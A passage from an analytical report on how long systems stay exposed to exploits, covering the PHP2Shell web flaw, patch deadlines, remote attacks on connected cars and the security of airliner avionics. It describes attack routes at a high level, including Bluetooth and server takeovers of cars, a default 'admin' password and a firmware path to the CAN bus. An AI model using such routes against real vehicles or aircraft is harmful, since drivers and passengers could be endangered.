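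If the exploit that Amazon saw on 17 October worked, a website that installed the patch immediately had been exposed for about four days, and one that was still vulnerable on 23 October had been exposed for at least six. Nobody has established whether the exploit worked or how the attacker learned of the flaws. Some sites had no easy patch to install. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), 73% of PHP installations run versions that no longer receive support. PHP's developers took the unusual step of supplying minimal fixes for three of those versions, but as source code, which many site owners would not know how to use.

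Attempts to exploit the flaws rose sharply. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. These counts include harmless traffic as well as attacks, since Fastly found that about a third of the traffic it stored came from tools that described themselves as defensive. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that some owners, including the Metropolitan Police in London, Dutch government services and Australia's cybersecurity agency, shut their sites instead of waiting. Taking a server offline ends its exposure but also stops the service.

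Three weeks later, ITPro's experts knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes the first success researchers could confirm, against a researcher's decoy servers. The worst case came to light on 26 October, when the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had combined the PHP flaws with one in the Linux kernel to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the American government. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, and their owners had left those pages open to the internet.

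Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* gives the main reason for the low total. An exploit for these flaws depends on how each server arranges its memory, so attackers usually have to adapt it for each target. People who think that flaws are not what limits harm can point to this case, in which attackers made millions of attempts to exploit a takeover flaw in 70% of websites but compromised only two dozen firewalls.

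AI can remove that obstacle, which weakens the argument. Adapting an exploit to a new target is skilled, repetitive work, and Hacktron, whose own AI agent hunts for flaws, tested AI models on it. The leading commercial models did it in hours, but the open-weight models Hacktron tried failed. In October, most criminals were still held back by work that the best models could already do cheaply, and Hacktron expects the gap between the two kinds of model to narrow. The next flaw of this kind could therefore do much more damage, even if it is no more severe.

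### Head starts, reporting duties and deadlines

The AI companies' preferred response is early access. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The results are good for companies that own their code. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Early access removes flaws before attackers have an exploit, so the window in the formula never opens.

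A head start helps defenders only if they use it to patch flaws. If open-weight models trail commercial ones by four to seven months, as AISI measured, something like the April version of Mythos Preview would be available to anyone between August and November. Hacktron's test suggests that the gap still existed in the autumn. But by 2 November maintainers had patched only 12.4% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Another few months at that rate seem unlikely to be enough, and money looks better spent on maintainers than on finding more flaws.

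More patches also mean more work for the people who install them, and more pairs of old and new code for attackers to compare. Like Anthropic, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), expects a dangerous transition, which *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* calls a "critical window of risk". For that period, Google advises organizations to stop trying to install every patch at once and to start with the flaws attackers are using. That is reasonable because attackers use so few flaws, provided that somebody notices the attacks in time.

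The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital components to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. These reports can bring the patch forward and help other owners know what to watch for. But makers can report only the flaws they know about, and Amazon, not PHP, saw the attempt of 17 October. Telling more people before a patch is available also increases the risk of a leak. The PHP Foundation suspects that advice it shared privately with a few providers of critical infrastructure leaked the night before the release.

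CISA is trying to speed up installation, the slowest step. Garrity describes a new directive that requires American federal agencies to install fixes for the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. The deadline depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them and whether the machine is exposed to the internet. Three days would have been quick enough for BeyondTrust and PaperCut, where attacks started around the fourth day, but not for React, where they started within hours.

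According to VulnCheck's figures, about 116 of the 495 exploited flaws were under attack before any deadline could start, and about 84 more came under attack during the first month. Cutting the time to patch from a month to three days could help with at most those 84, or 17%. Getting owners who never patch to do so within a month would help with about 295, or 60%. The 84 may cause a disproportionate share of the damage, since attackers tend to move fastest on flaws that affect the most machines. Still, for most organisations, making sure flaws are patched within a month would be the larger improvement.

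The deadline also depends on knowing which flaws are under attack. Attackers used 61 flaws against VulnCheck's decoy servers in the first half of the year, and CISA had listed 12 of them. CISA listed the PHP flaws five days after the patch and nine days after the attempt that Amazon recorded. If a three-day deadline ran from the listing, an agency that met it would have fixed the flaws by 29 October, after up to twelve days of exposure.

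## Can an attacker take control of cars?

A three-day deadline is reasonable for an office server, because its owner can install a patch the day it comes out. A car's owner has to wait for the carmaker to build the patch into its own software, test it and send it out. That wait is more dangerous if the flaw lets an attacker turn the steering wheel, which could kill people, than if it only lets them turn on the wipers.

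### How a connected car is laid out

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Modern Vehicle Cybersecurity Trends* (2025) describes how the industry kept adding simple devices for single jobs, such as measuring wheel speed or monitoring whether a door is open. Other units control the engine, brakes and steering. The units exchange short messages over an internal network, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN bus). Basic CAN gives a unit no way to check who sent a message, so an intruder who can write to the right part of the network can impersonate the unit that normally sends the commands.

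Two units connect a car to outside devices and networks. The entertainment unit runs the screen, music and navigation, and links to phones by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The telematics unit exchanges data and commands with the maker's servers over its own mobile connection, which Quarkslab says also carries emergency calls. The maker's phone app usually sends its commands through those servers. When an owner taps "unlock", the server checks the account and passes the command to the telematics unit, so anyone who controls the account can unlock the car.

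To segment both units from the brakes and steering, carmakers often use a gateway, a unit that passes on only permitted messages.

### Through the car's own connections

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes through its entertainment system, as Volny's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy* recounts. The car's internal barriers were too weak to stop them. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, each of which needed a software update, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*.

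A similar attack worked on a much newer car, a 2020 Nissan Leaf. PCAutomotive, a security company in Budapest, took control of it after practising on a test bench made from spare parts bought online, according to Macitynet's *Gli hacker prendono il controllo totale di Nissan LEAF*. Its researchers tracked the car, listened to the people inside and moved the steering while the car was in motion. They first got in by Bluetooth. They then opened a mobile connection that let them send commands from anywhere, according to AutoSpies' *Hackers Discover SEVERE Vulnerability With Nissan Leaf*, so an attacker would need to be near each car only once. One of the flaws they reported to Nissan and its suppliers in 2023 and 2024 was poor filtering of messages between the car's internal networks.

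The same company, now called PCA Cyber Security, gained less control over a Volkswagen ID.4. In November 2026 it showed reporters from The Times that it could track the car, read messages on a connected phone, record a conversation through the emergency-call microphone, and operate the heating, wipers and sunroof. Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026) reports that the researchers bypassed the protection that isolates the entertainment system from other parts of the car. Volkswagen says they could not control the steering, brakes or accelerator.

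That claim comes from the maker, but PCA's demonstration supports it. PCA had already moved a Nissan's steering and would surely have liked to do it again, but did not show it this time. Focus.ua's *Программное обеспечение автомобилей имеет сотни уязвимостей* reports that researchers at another company, Fortify Labs, had a similar result with the BYD Shark 6, reaching location data, phone calls, lights and wipers.

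The Bluetooth attack on the ID.4 was also hard to carry out in a car park. Volkswagen said in 2025 that the attacker had to be within 5 to 7 metres, the ignition had to be on, the entertainment system had to be in pairing mode and someone in the car had to approve the connection, BeyondMachines reports. heise online's *PerfektBlue* rated the danger as generally much lower than the researchers suggested. PCA warns, however, that some makers may have set up the same Bluetooth software so that an attacker can reach the flaws before anyone approves a connection.

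The repair took far longer than the attack deserved. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* says it took 18 months, but the dates that PCA and the Bluetooth software's supplier have published make it longer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | PCA tells OpenSynergy, the supplier, about four flaws |
| 19 June 2024 | PCA tells Volkswagen |
| September 2024 | OpenSynergy sends patches to its customers |
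| July 2025 | PCA publishes its findings |
| November 2026 | Volkswagen sends a fix to ID. cars with older software |

OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue* confirms the May and September dates, and Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026) gives the other dates. The repair reached the oldest cars more than 28 months after Volkswagen heard about the flaws. The supplier wrote it in about four months, and it took another 26 to reach those cars. Volkswagen says it fixed its newer software quickly. Cybernews puts the number of affected cars in the hundreds of thousands.

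Some of these flaws are in equipment the carmaker didn't supply. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* examined six add-on systems for controlling a car from a phone and found critical flaws in three, including two that dealers install. UC San Diego estimates that at least 2.2 million cars have vulnerable systems, mostly cars sold by dealers in Southern California since 2017. An attacker in Bluetooth range could unlock the doors or immobilise the engine. The supplier released a patch on 20 July 2026, but owners have to install it themselves, and many may not know their car has the system.

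### Through the carmaker's servers

A Bluetooth attack reaches one car at a time, but in November 2026 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry described an attack that could have reached every customer account on two carmakers' login servers. The servers had an administration page that still accepted the factory password, "admin". Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* reports that the researchers got past a protective filter, ran their own code on the servers and could then take over any account.

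With an account, the researchers could locate the car, lock and unlock it, sound the horn, and start and stop the engine, just as the owner's app can. They tested this on a car with its owner standing beside it, because a server can accept a command that the car never carries out, and the car unlocked and started. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* adds that the owner's app stayed logged in during a takeover and that the researchers could divert its notifications, so a victim might not have noticed.

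Shah and Curry couldn't steer or brake the car because the app has no command for either. That protects a car less than a gateway inside it would. The two tested only cars they owned or had permission to use, and reported the flaw once they had shown what an account could do. A hostile intruder with code running on a carmaker's servers would have kept looking for a way into other systems.

Both companies fixed the flaw about two hours after receiving the report. In a separate attack on one carmaker's Australian systems, the researchers started from a car's number plate. The carmaker had left administrator credentials inside the Android app it gave to every customer, according to iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*.

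Shah and Curry had found much the same weakness before. In 2024 they gained access to Subaru's service for connected cars. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, an attacker could have started, stopped or unlocked any of these cars in the United States, Canada or Japan, and read a year of each car's location history, accurate to within five metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT's *A vulnerability in Subaru Starlink allows remote hacking of vehicles* (2025). Kia took about two months to fix a flaw that let attackers unlock and start its cars using only a number plate, according to Stumpf's *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate* (2024).

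Even two months is short compared with the ID.4 case. A server flaw exposes far more cars, but the maker can end the exposure window for all of them by patching its own servers, without owners doing anything.

The two-hour figure understates the carmakers' exposure because it counts only from when the flaw was reported. The factory password had presumably worked since the servers were set up. Neither of the researchers' posts mentions malicious use or whether they checked for it, so nobody outside the companies knows how long the exposure lasted or who else found the page.

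### From the servers into the car

The most worrying of these cases is an audit of an unnamed carmaker that the security company Kaspersky presented in October 2025, because it combined the reach of a server attack with access to driving functions. According to IT-Online, the researchers began with a zero-day in a contractor's web application, then found weak passwords and stored credentials that let them reach the servers controlling the cars' telematics units.

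Those servers could send new firmware to the units. The researchers found they could use this function to install modified firmware, which gave them access to the car's CAN bus and from there to the engine, transmission and other systems. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) says attackers could have forced a gear change or turned off the engine while someone was driving, in any of the maker's connected cars.

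Kaspersky's claim is about what attackers could do. Its announcement describes no test on a moving car, doesn't mention steering or brakes, and gives no number of vehicles or repair time. The company also sells protection against such attacks. Still, its audit found no barrier strong enough to stop an intruder between a contractor's website and the engine. Kaspersky advised the maker, among other things, to make the telematics unit check that commands are authentic.

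| Case | What an attacker could control | Vehicles exposed | What limited the attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Steering, brakes | About 1.4 million recalled | No effective barrier in the car | Recall to install an update |
| Volkswagen ID.4 | Microphone, location, phone data, heating, wipers, sunroof | Hundreds of thousands | Bluetooth range, approval in the car, separation of driving controls | Over 28 months for the oldest software |
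| Shah and Curry's two carmakers | Locks, engine start and stop, horn, location | Any connected car on the affected accounts | The app's short list of commands | About two hours after the report |
| Kaspersky's audit | Engine, transmission | All connected cars of one maker | No effective barrier reported | Not published |

These cases are a biased sample because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. They show that some cars have had a path to the driving controls, but they can't be used to estimate what share of cars has one.

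### Where researchers find car flaws

Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 car-related vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, covering January 2022 to September 2024, and compared them with research on the previous decade. The largest group, 36.2%, was in external applications (websites, phone apps and cloud services), followed by software built into the vehicle at 23.5%. According to New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, the external share had nearly tripled, and about 45% of the flaws were rated high in severity and another 16% critical.

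Part of the shift may come from where people look. Anyone with a browser can test a carmaker's website, but testing a brake controller requires the hardware. This bias makes the result less useful for measuring how secure a car's parts are, but more useful for predicting attacks, since criminals also prefer targets they can test remotely.

Two other collections show a similar pattern. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, examined 1,663 flaws from 2018 to 2024 and found a shift towards external software from 2022 onwards. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) places 321 flaws, or 49.5% of its collection, outside the vehicle, 245 of them in cloud platforms. This figure may be higher partly because a carmaker can repair its own servers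 without publishing a CVE entry, so public databases miss some server flaws.

Basu cautions that the findings don't mean every reported flaw is open to remote attack or gives access to the driving controls, and the study can't show what share of cars someone could hack. Sözcü reports that CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities included 17 car-related flaws from the period. If all 17 are in the study's sample, about 4% of the sampled flaws are known to have been exploited, higher than the 1.4% that VulnCheck found for flaws of every kind. But a listing doesn't mean that anyone attacked a car, because cars share chips and software with phones and other devices.

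One mistake in shared code can affect several makers, as the Bluetooth flaws did. The team scanned 20 open-source projects used in car software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* notes that finding a vulnerable library in a project doesn't prove that every car using related software contains an exploitable version.

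### Updates as repair and as risk

Carmakers can now send many repairs over the air, through the car's mobile connection or the owner's Wi-Fi. According to Perforce, Harman, a company that supplies such systems, estimated the cost of a one-gigabyte update at $66.50 per vehicle, compared with $500 for a software recall before over-the-air updates existed. At those rates, a recall the size of the Jeep's, 1.4 million vehicles, would cost about $93 million instead of $700 million.

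The repair still doesn't reach every car. ecomento's *VW bringt Batterie-Vorkonditionierung per Update in ältere ID.-Modelle* (2026) lists conditions for Volkswagen's November update, including a recent enough version of the old software, the owner's consent and a battery at least half full. For an earlier security update, Volkswagen warned ID.4 owners that they would not be able to drive for an hour or more and might not be able to open the doors. Dealers had a separate procedure for cars on which that update failed. If nine in ten cars independently met each of four such conditions, about two thirds (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%) would get the update at the first attempt. Clubic's *Écoute de l’habitacle et suivi GPS* reports that cars with version 4 of the software have to visit a workshop.

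Volkswagen says part of its delay came from having to change a planned update schedule and repeat its checks. Some of this is sensible, because a bad update to a car can do more damage than a bad update to a phone. But it means a flaw can be public for over a year while the fix waits for release.

The main international rules are United Nations Regulations 155 and 156. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a system for managing cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 requires one for managing software updates. A maker needs both systems for type approval, the official permission to sell a model, so regulators can block the sale of a model that fails. Mest Motor's *Så sårbar är din bil för hackare* (2023) gives the start dates for Regulation 155 as July 2022 for new models and July 2024 for all new cars. The American road-safety agency has published guidance recommending layered protection.

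David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs a company that sells security testing, doubts that Regulation 155 changes much in practice. In Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025), he says that carmakers treat it as a report to write, and that Audi was still shipping software with well-known vulnerabilities in 2024. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the ID.4's history supports him on one point, since Volkswagen's update was slow to arrive even though the company had a system for managing updates.

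Remote updates also create the path that Kaspersky used. To protect updates, the maker usually signs each one digitally with a secret key, and the car refuses anything without a valid signature. This stops an intruder who can only send files to cars, but not one who steals the key or gets into the system that signs the updates. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* finds that disclosed flaws in update systems cluster in the cloud stages, before the software reaches the vehicle.

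Criminals have already used an update system in this way. In June 2026 Kaspersky found malware that spread through the built-in updaters of Android entertainment units made by DoFun. AutoTechInsight's *Kaspersky discovers Android malware targeting vehicle infotainment head units* describes it as the first documented campaign of its kind. The Hacker News' *Automotive Security* says the malware's purpose was advertising fraud and building a proxy network, in which criminals send their own traffic through other people's devices. That choice fits the argument that the hard part is turning access to cars into income.

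### Could someone attack a whole fleet?

Locking, unlocking or tracking a large fleet at once looks entirely plausible. Shah and Curry had access to every account they would have needed, although sending commands to all those cars might have set off alarms. Causing crashes is much harder, because fewer cars qualify at each step:

cars affected = connected cars × share being driven × share with a path to the driving controls × share on which the attack works

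Suppose a maker has 2 million connected cars, and 5% are on the road at any moment. If a tenth of those have a path to the driving controls, and the attack works on half of that tenth, it affects 2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5,000 moving cars. These figures are invented, but 5,000 cars losing power on the road at once would be a disaster. An attack that only immobilises parked cars doesn't need a path to the steering. If it worked on half of the other 1.9 million cars, it would strand 950,000.

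For a maker with weaknesses like those in Kaspersky's audit, the third term would be much higher, possibly close to 1, because the same update command reached all of the audited maker's connected cars. However, different models have different electronics, so an attacker would have to prepare for each. Volkswagen sends its updates in waves, and a hostile update sent the same way would take time to spread, giving the company a chance to notice the first reports of problems. Nobody has publicly shown an attack on many moving cars at once, and such a test is unlikely because it would be dangerous.

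AI helps most with the early steps of an attack, because the servers, websites and apps around a car are the kind of software that models already attack well. Shah and Curry spent a couple of weeks working out how the Australian login system was used. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search the system for unprotected addresses, and the model found one that let them overwrite any user's password, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. The researchers worked out the rest of the attack themselves. Kaspersky's route included searching a contractor's records for stored credentials, which language models do cheaply, as Carlini and colleagues found with the Enron emails.

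The later steps still require car hardware to practise on. The bench of spare parts for the Nissan Leaf suggests that getting it takes money and patience more than special access. AI could read the firmware and suggest which messages control the engine, but someone would still have to connect the parts and check what happens. This hinders a criminal working alone much more than it does an intelligence service.

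Attackers probably aren't held back by a shortage of flaws in cars. On the first day of the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in January 2026, researchers demonstrated 37 new zero-days in car-related systems and earned $516,500, or about $14,000 per zero-day (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). PCA counted 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, up 30% from the first, and the number of high-severity ones rose from 75 to 161. Part of the rise could be due to more searching, with or without AI.

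Attackers' lack of motive probably protects cars more. Wooderson, an expert interviewed by Auto Express, argues that most criminals want money and gain little by making cars crash, though he accepts that hostile states are a consideration. Criminals can also hurt a carmaker without touching its cars. An attack in 2025, for example, stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories.

Stranding drivers is easier to profit from than taking control of their cars, because the company whose service is disrupted has a reason to pay. In March 2026 an attack on Intoxalock, which makes breath-test devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars, left hundreds of drivers in 46 American states unable to start theirs, according to daily.dev's *Connected Vehicle Cyberattack Exposes Hidden Risks*. The attackers didn't need to find a flaw in any car, because the devices locked the cars when they lost contact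 with the company's servers, even for drivers who had passed the test.

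## Can an attacker take control of aircraft?

An attack on an airliner's controls could kill hundreds of people at once, because a pilot can't pull over the way a driver can. There is no public record of one succeeding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American federal agencies, knew of no successful cyberattack on avionics when it published *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) in July. Avionics are the electronics that fly, navigate and monitor an aircraft. GAO had said the same six years earlier. The finding covers only reported attacks, and a government that discovered an attack might keep it secret.

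### How an airliner keeps its networks apart

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) describes how engineers usually divide an airliner's systems into three groups, called domains. The aircraft control domain contains the flight controls, navigation and smoke detection. The airline information domain serves the crew and mechanics, and includes the electronic flight bag, a tablet or built-in computer that has replaced the pilots' paper charts and manuals. The passenger domain contains the entertainment screens, cabin lighting and Wi-Fi.

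Passengers want to see the aircraft's position, so some data has to leave the control domain. Manufacturers send it over a link that physically carries data one way only. The flight controls need nothing from the cabin, so there is no return path for an attacker to use. This is stronger protection than a car's gateway, which passes some messages in both directions and can let in a hostile message that looks permitted. PCAutomotive exploited this kind of poor filtering in the Nissan Leaf.

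Many airliners also have a switch in the wheels that senses the aircraft's weight. The avionics install new software only when the aircraft is on the ground, so even an intruder who reached the update system could not change the software in flight.

GAO warns that the three domains are a way of thinking about aircraft and that actual designs vary widely. Many older airliners use a data standard from 1977 that sends data in one direction along each connection. Newer ones use a faster two-way network, partly so that mechanics can see the condition of each part, and rely more on firewalls to block unwanted traffic. Makers of older aircraft added few security controls because nothing on board connected to the internet, but some airlines have since fitted satellite and wireless links.

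### The links that cross

An airliner can't be sealed off completely, because pilots need weather reports and mechanics need to install software. GAO's 2020 report covers most of the links below.

| Link | What it carries | What an attacker might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ACARS, a radio text-message system | Flight plans and weather, some of it sent straight to the navigation computer | Send a false flight plan, because the system can't check who sent a message |
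| Electronic flight bag | Charts, checklists and calculations | Infect the device and spread to systems connected to it |
| Gatelink, a data connection at the airport | Maintenance and operations data after landing | Infect the ground equipment and disrupt the airport's work |
| Software loading by mechanics | New avionics software | Install malicious software while the aircraft is parked |
| ADS-B, a position broadcast | Position, altitude and speed | Make false aircraft appear, or hide a real one |
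| Satellite internet | Passenger data and some crew data | Listen in |

The flight bag deserves the most attention because it could connect ordinary software to the control domain. Until recently, these devices could not reach flight systems in the air, but GAO found that vendors were developing versions that send instructions directly to the navigation computer during a flight. An attacker could then try to reach that computer through a tablet that the pilot may also use for other things.

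In 2020 an Oxford researcher showed that his team could use home television equipment to intercept passengers' data sent over satellite links, as well as data from an electronic flight bag on a Chinese airline's network, according to Aviation Today (2020). This interception gave the team no way to send commands.

Separating networks does little against false radio messages, because the receiver has to accept outside signals to work. Pilots and air traffic controllers are the main defence. GAO notes that a pilot who sees a nonexistent aircraft might change course, but that controllers could help sort out the confusion. A crew could probably also catch a false flight plan by comparing it with the route they agreed with controllers. This defence is weaker in fog just before landing, when pilots depend on a radio beam to line up with the runway. Researchers have shown that an attacker can imitate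 that beam.

### The Boeing 757 test

In September 2016 a team led by the US Department of Homeland Security got into the systems of a Boeing 757. Robert Hickey, the official in charge, described the test at a conference a year later (Aviation Today, 2017). The team received the aircraft on 19 September and got in two days later. They worked by radio, without touching the aircraft or getting help from an insider, and used equipment that could pass through airport security. The aircraft was parked at the airport in Atlantic City, according to Security Today's *Boeing 757 Hacked by DHS in Test* (2017), and the details are classified.

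Hickey said that the team had established "a presence on the systems of the aircraft". He did not say which systems, or whether the team could have affected anything the pilots rely on. A summary in AVweb's *DHS Hacked Airliner Systems* described this as "comprehensive access", which is more than he claimed. Boeing said it firmly believed that the test had found no cyber vulnerability in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft. Both accounts could be true if the team got in through radio equipment that an airline had added, but this is a guess that outsiders can't check because of the classification.

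AVweb also reports that the department believed about 90% of the fleet had similar weaknesses, with newer models better protected. Boeing stopped making the 757 in 2004, but United, Delta and American were still flying it when CBS News covered the test in *Experts working with Homeland Security hacked into Boeing 757*.

The researchers concluded that the result probably posed no major risk because an attack took so much expertise, according to AIN's *Boeing 757 Hacked in DHS Test* (2018). That reason is weaker now that AI models supply expertise. A better reason for calm is that Hickey's team had an airliner to work on for as long as they needed, whereas an attacker would have to buy or borrow one, or practise on aircraft in service and risk being noticed.

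### The Boeing 787 firmware

Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, worked without an aircraft. In 2018 he found a Boeing server that was open to the internet and held firmware for the networks of the 787 and 737. Dark Reading's *Boeing 787 On-Board Network Vulnerable to Remote Hacking, Researcher Says* (2019) describes how he then analysed the machine code of a Honeywell component that helps keep the 787's networks apart, and found many memory-safety flaws. Santamarta argued that an attacker could take over this component from the internet, or from the airline's wireless network at the airport, and reach the more sensitive network behind it. He also found two airline servers for communicating with parked 787s that were open to the internet.

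He said an intruder who got that far might try to load new firmware into the avionics. He did not know whether the avionics units check that new software is genuine, because he had none to test. "Basically, you need a 787 to determine the impact," he said.

Boeing said it had tested the claims in laboratories and on an airplane, and that the 787's other defences stopped the attack. It accused IOActive of using "rudimentary tools" and ignoring Boeing's results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, said it was satisfied with the assessment but does not disclose details of manufacturers' security, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019). Santamarta replied that Boeing and Honeywell had both confirmed the flaws were real, and that Boeing had repeatedly declined to say which version of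 the firmware it had tested.

Boeing's test was better because it included the parts Santamarta lacked, but Boeing had an interest in the outcome and did not publish the test. I mostly agree with Boeing that these flaws alone do not endanger a flight, and with Santamarta that they still matter. In the earlier example, an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three independent layers. If one layer turns out to offer almost no protection, the chance of getting through all three rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in a hundred, and pilots would notice nothing.

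### The collision-avoidance system

Every large airliner carries a system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (January 2025) describes two flaws in it. The first could let an attacker make false aircraft appear on the cockpit display and possibly trigger an instruction to climb or descend. The second could let an attacker who impersonates a ground station switch those instructions off.

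The researchers came from the University of Genoa, the Swiss defence procurement agency and an Italian defence studies centre. According to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*, they worked in a laboratory but used certified equipment of the kind that airliners carry. CISA consulted the FAA and concluded that an attack needs very specific conditions and is unlikely outside a laboratory. It had no reports of anyone trying. OPSGROUP, a pilots' group, looked into the question after false alerts near Washington and found no sign that anyone had used the published flaw.

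The first flaw has no fix, but airlines can remove the second by moving to the newer ACAS X system or upgrading the transponder, the radio unit that answers other aircraft. Both flaws are in the TCAS II standard, so they affect every maker that followed it, and patching one maker's software would not help. The system has to accept signals from unfamiliar aircraft and cannot verify which are real.

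Switching the instructions off does harm only if two aircraft are on a collision course at the time and the controllers and pilots have both missed it. A false alarm could do harm by itself, though mostly by making pilots manoeuvre unnecessarily. CISA adds that neither attack works remotely. The attacker has to be within radio range, so only nearby aircraft are at risk.

| Case | What researchers showed in a laboratory | What anyone showed on an aircraft | Reply |
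|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 757, 2016 | Nothing published | Access by radio to unnamed systems of a parked aircraft | Boeing: the test found no vulnerability |
| Boeing 787, 2019 | Flaws in one network component | Boeing says its own test blocked the attack | FAA: satisfied with the assessment |
| TCAS II, 2025 | False alerts, and alerts switched off, on certified equipment | Nothing | CISA: unlikely outside a laboratory |

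Nobody did any of this to an aircraft in flight. Such a test would be dangerous, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that an attack would fail.

### What certification adds

The regulator has to certify the design of a new aircraft model before an airline can fly it. According to GAO, the FAA's standard for acceptable risk is a chance of one in a billion or less that an individual member of the public is injured. Manufacturers meet standards like this with extensive testing and redundancy, meaning several units that do the same job.

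Redundancy works much better against accidents than against attackers. Suppose each of three flight computers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if all three run the same software, an attacker's exploit for one also works on the others, so the chance that all three fail is close to the chance that the exploit works. Manufacturers can reduce this problem by using different hardware and software in each computer, but that costs more.

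The FAA therefore has to consider deliberate interference separately. Its general rules for airliners do not cover it, so the agency writes "special conditions" for each new design with a novel kind of connection. The maker assesses the risks, proposes tests and carries them out while FAA engineers or their delegates watch. In 2020 GAO found that FAA inspectors relied on the maker to point out security problems in the system designs instead of looking for them themselves, and that few of the engineers had any training in cybersecurity. It also found that the FAA did not routinely require an independent team to test the aircraft, and that makers did not have to tell airlines what tests they had done.

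The FAA accepted five of GAO's six recommendations. It declined to consider independent security testing of aircraft already in service, a kind of test that could have settled the 787 dispute.

### How certification slows repairs

Certification also applies to changes. Industry officials told GAO that changing a single line of safety-critical flight software can take a year and cost about $1 million because of the required testing and review. If an attacker already has an exploit for a flaw in such software when the maker starts fixing it, the attacker could have about a year to use the exploit.

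Makers are in a better position than attackers to use AI on avionics, because they have the source code and the hardware to test it on. The crude estimate given earlier was that a 787 with very good software would have about 200 to 700 vulnerabilities. If AI found all of them and each needed its own safety-critical change, the repairs would cost $200 million to $700 million. The true cost would be much lower, because makers can combine many changes into one release and much of the software isn't safety-critical. But the backlog of repairs would probably be worse in aviation than at Project Glasswing, where flaws were easy to find but slow to fix.

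AI helps an attacker less here. Santamarta's work on the Honeywell code required him to read machine code skillfully, which AI agents now do well, as the results on Windows services showed. But he got stuck because he had no avionics hardware, and a model would have got stuck at the same point. An attacker also has to obtain the firmware, and Boeing took its exposed files down within 24 hours of hearing about them.

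### Repairing 6,000 aircraft in three days

Airlines can install a fix quickly once they have one, even though certification is slow. An accident in 2025 gave an unusually good measure of how quickly. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that on 30 October a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet, causing minor injuries to four flight attendants and 18 passengers. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. No attacker was involved, but the repair was a software change to a flight-control computer, so installing it was similar to installing a security patch.

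European and American regulators ordered airlines to fix the computers before the aircraft flew again. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warns that the fault could move the aircraft's nose sharply enough to exceed the strength of its structure. The FAA set a deadline of 12:01 a.m. on 30 November, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*.

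Airbus reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed work. That is equivalent to halving the number about every 12 hours, almost three times as fast as web server owners dealt with the React flaw. The real rate was somewhat lower, because several airlines found that fewer of their aircraft were affected than they had first thought. By comparison, Volkswagen took over 28 months to get a fix to its oldest ID. cars.

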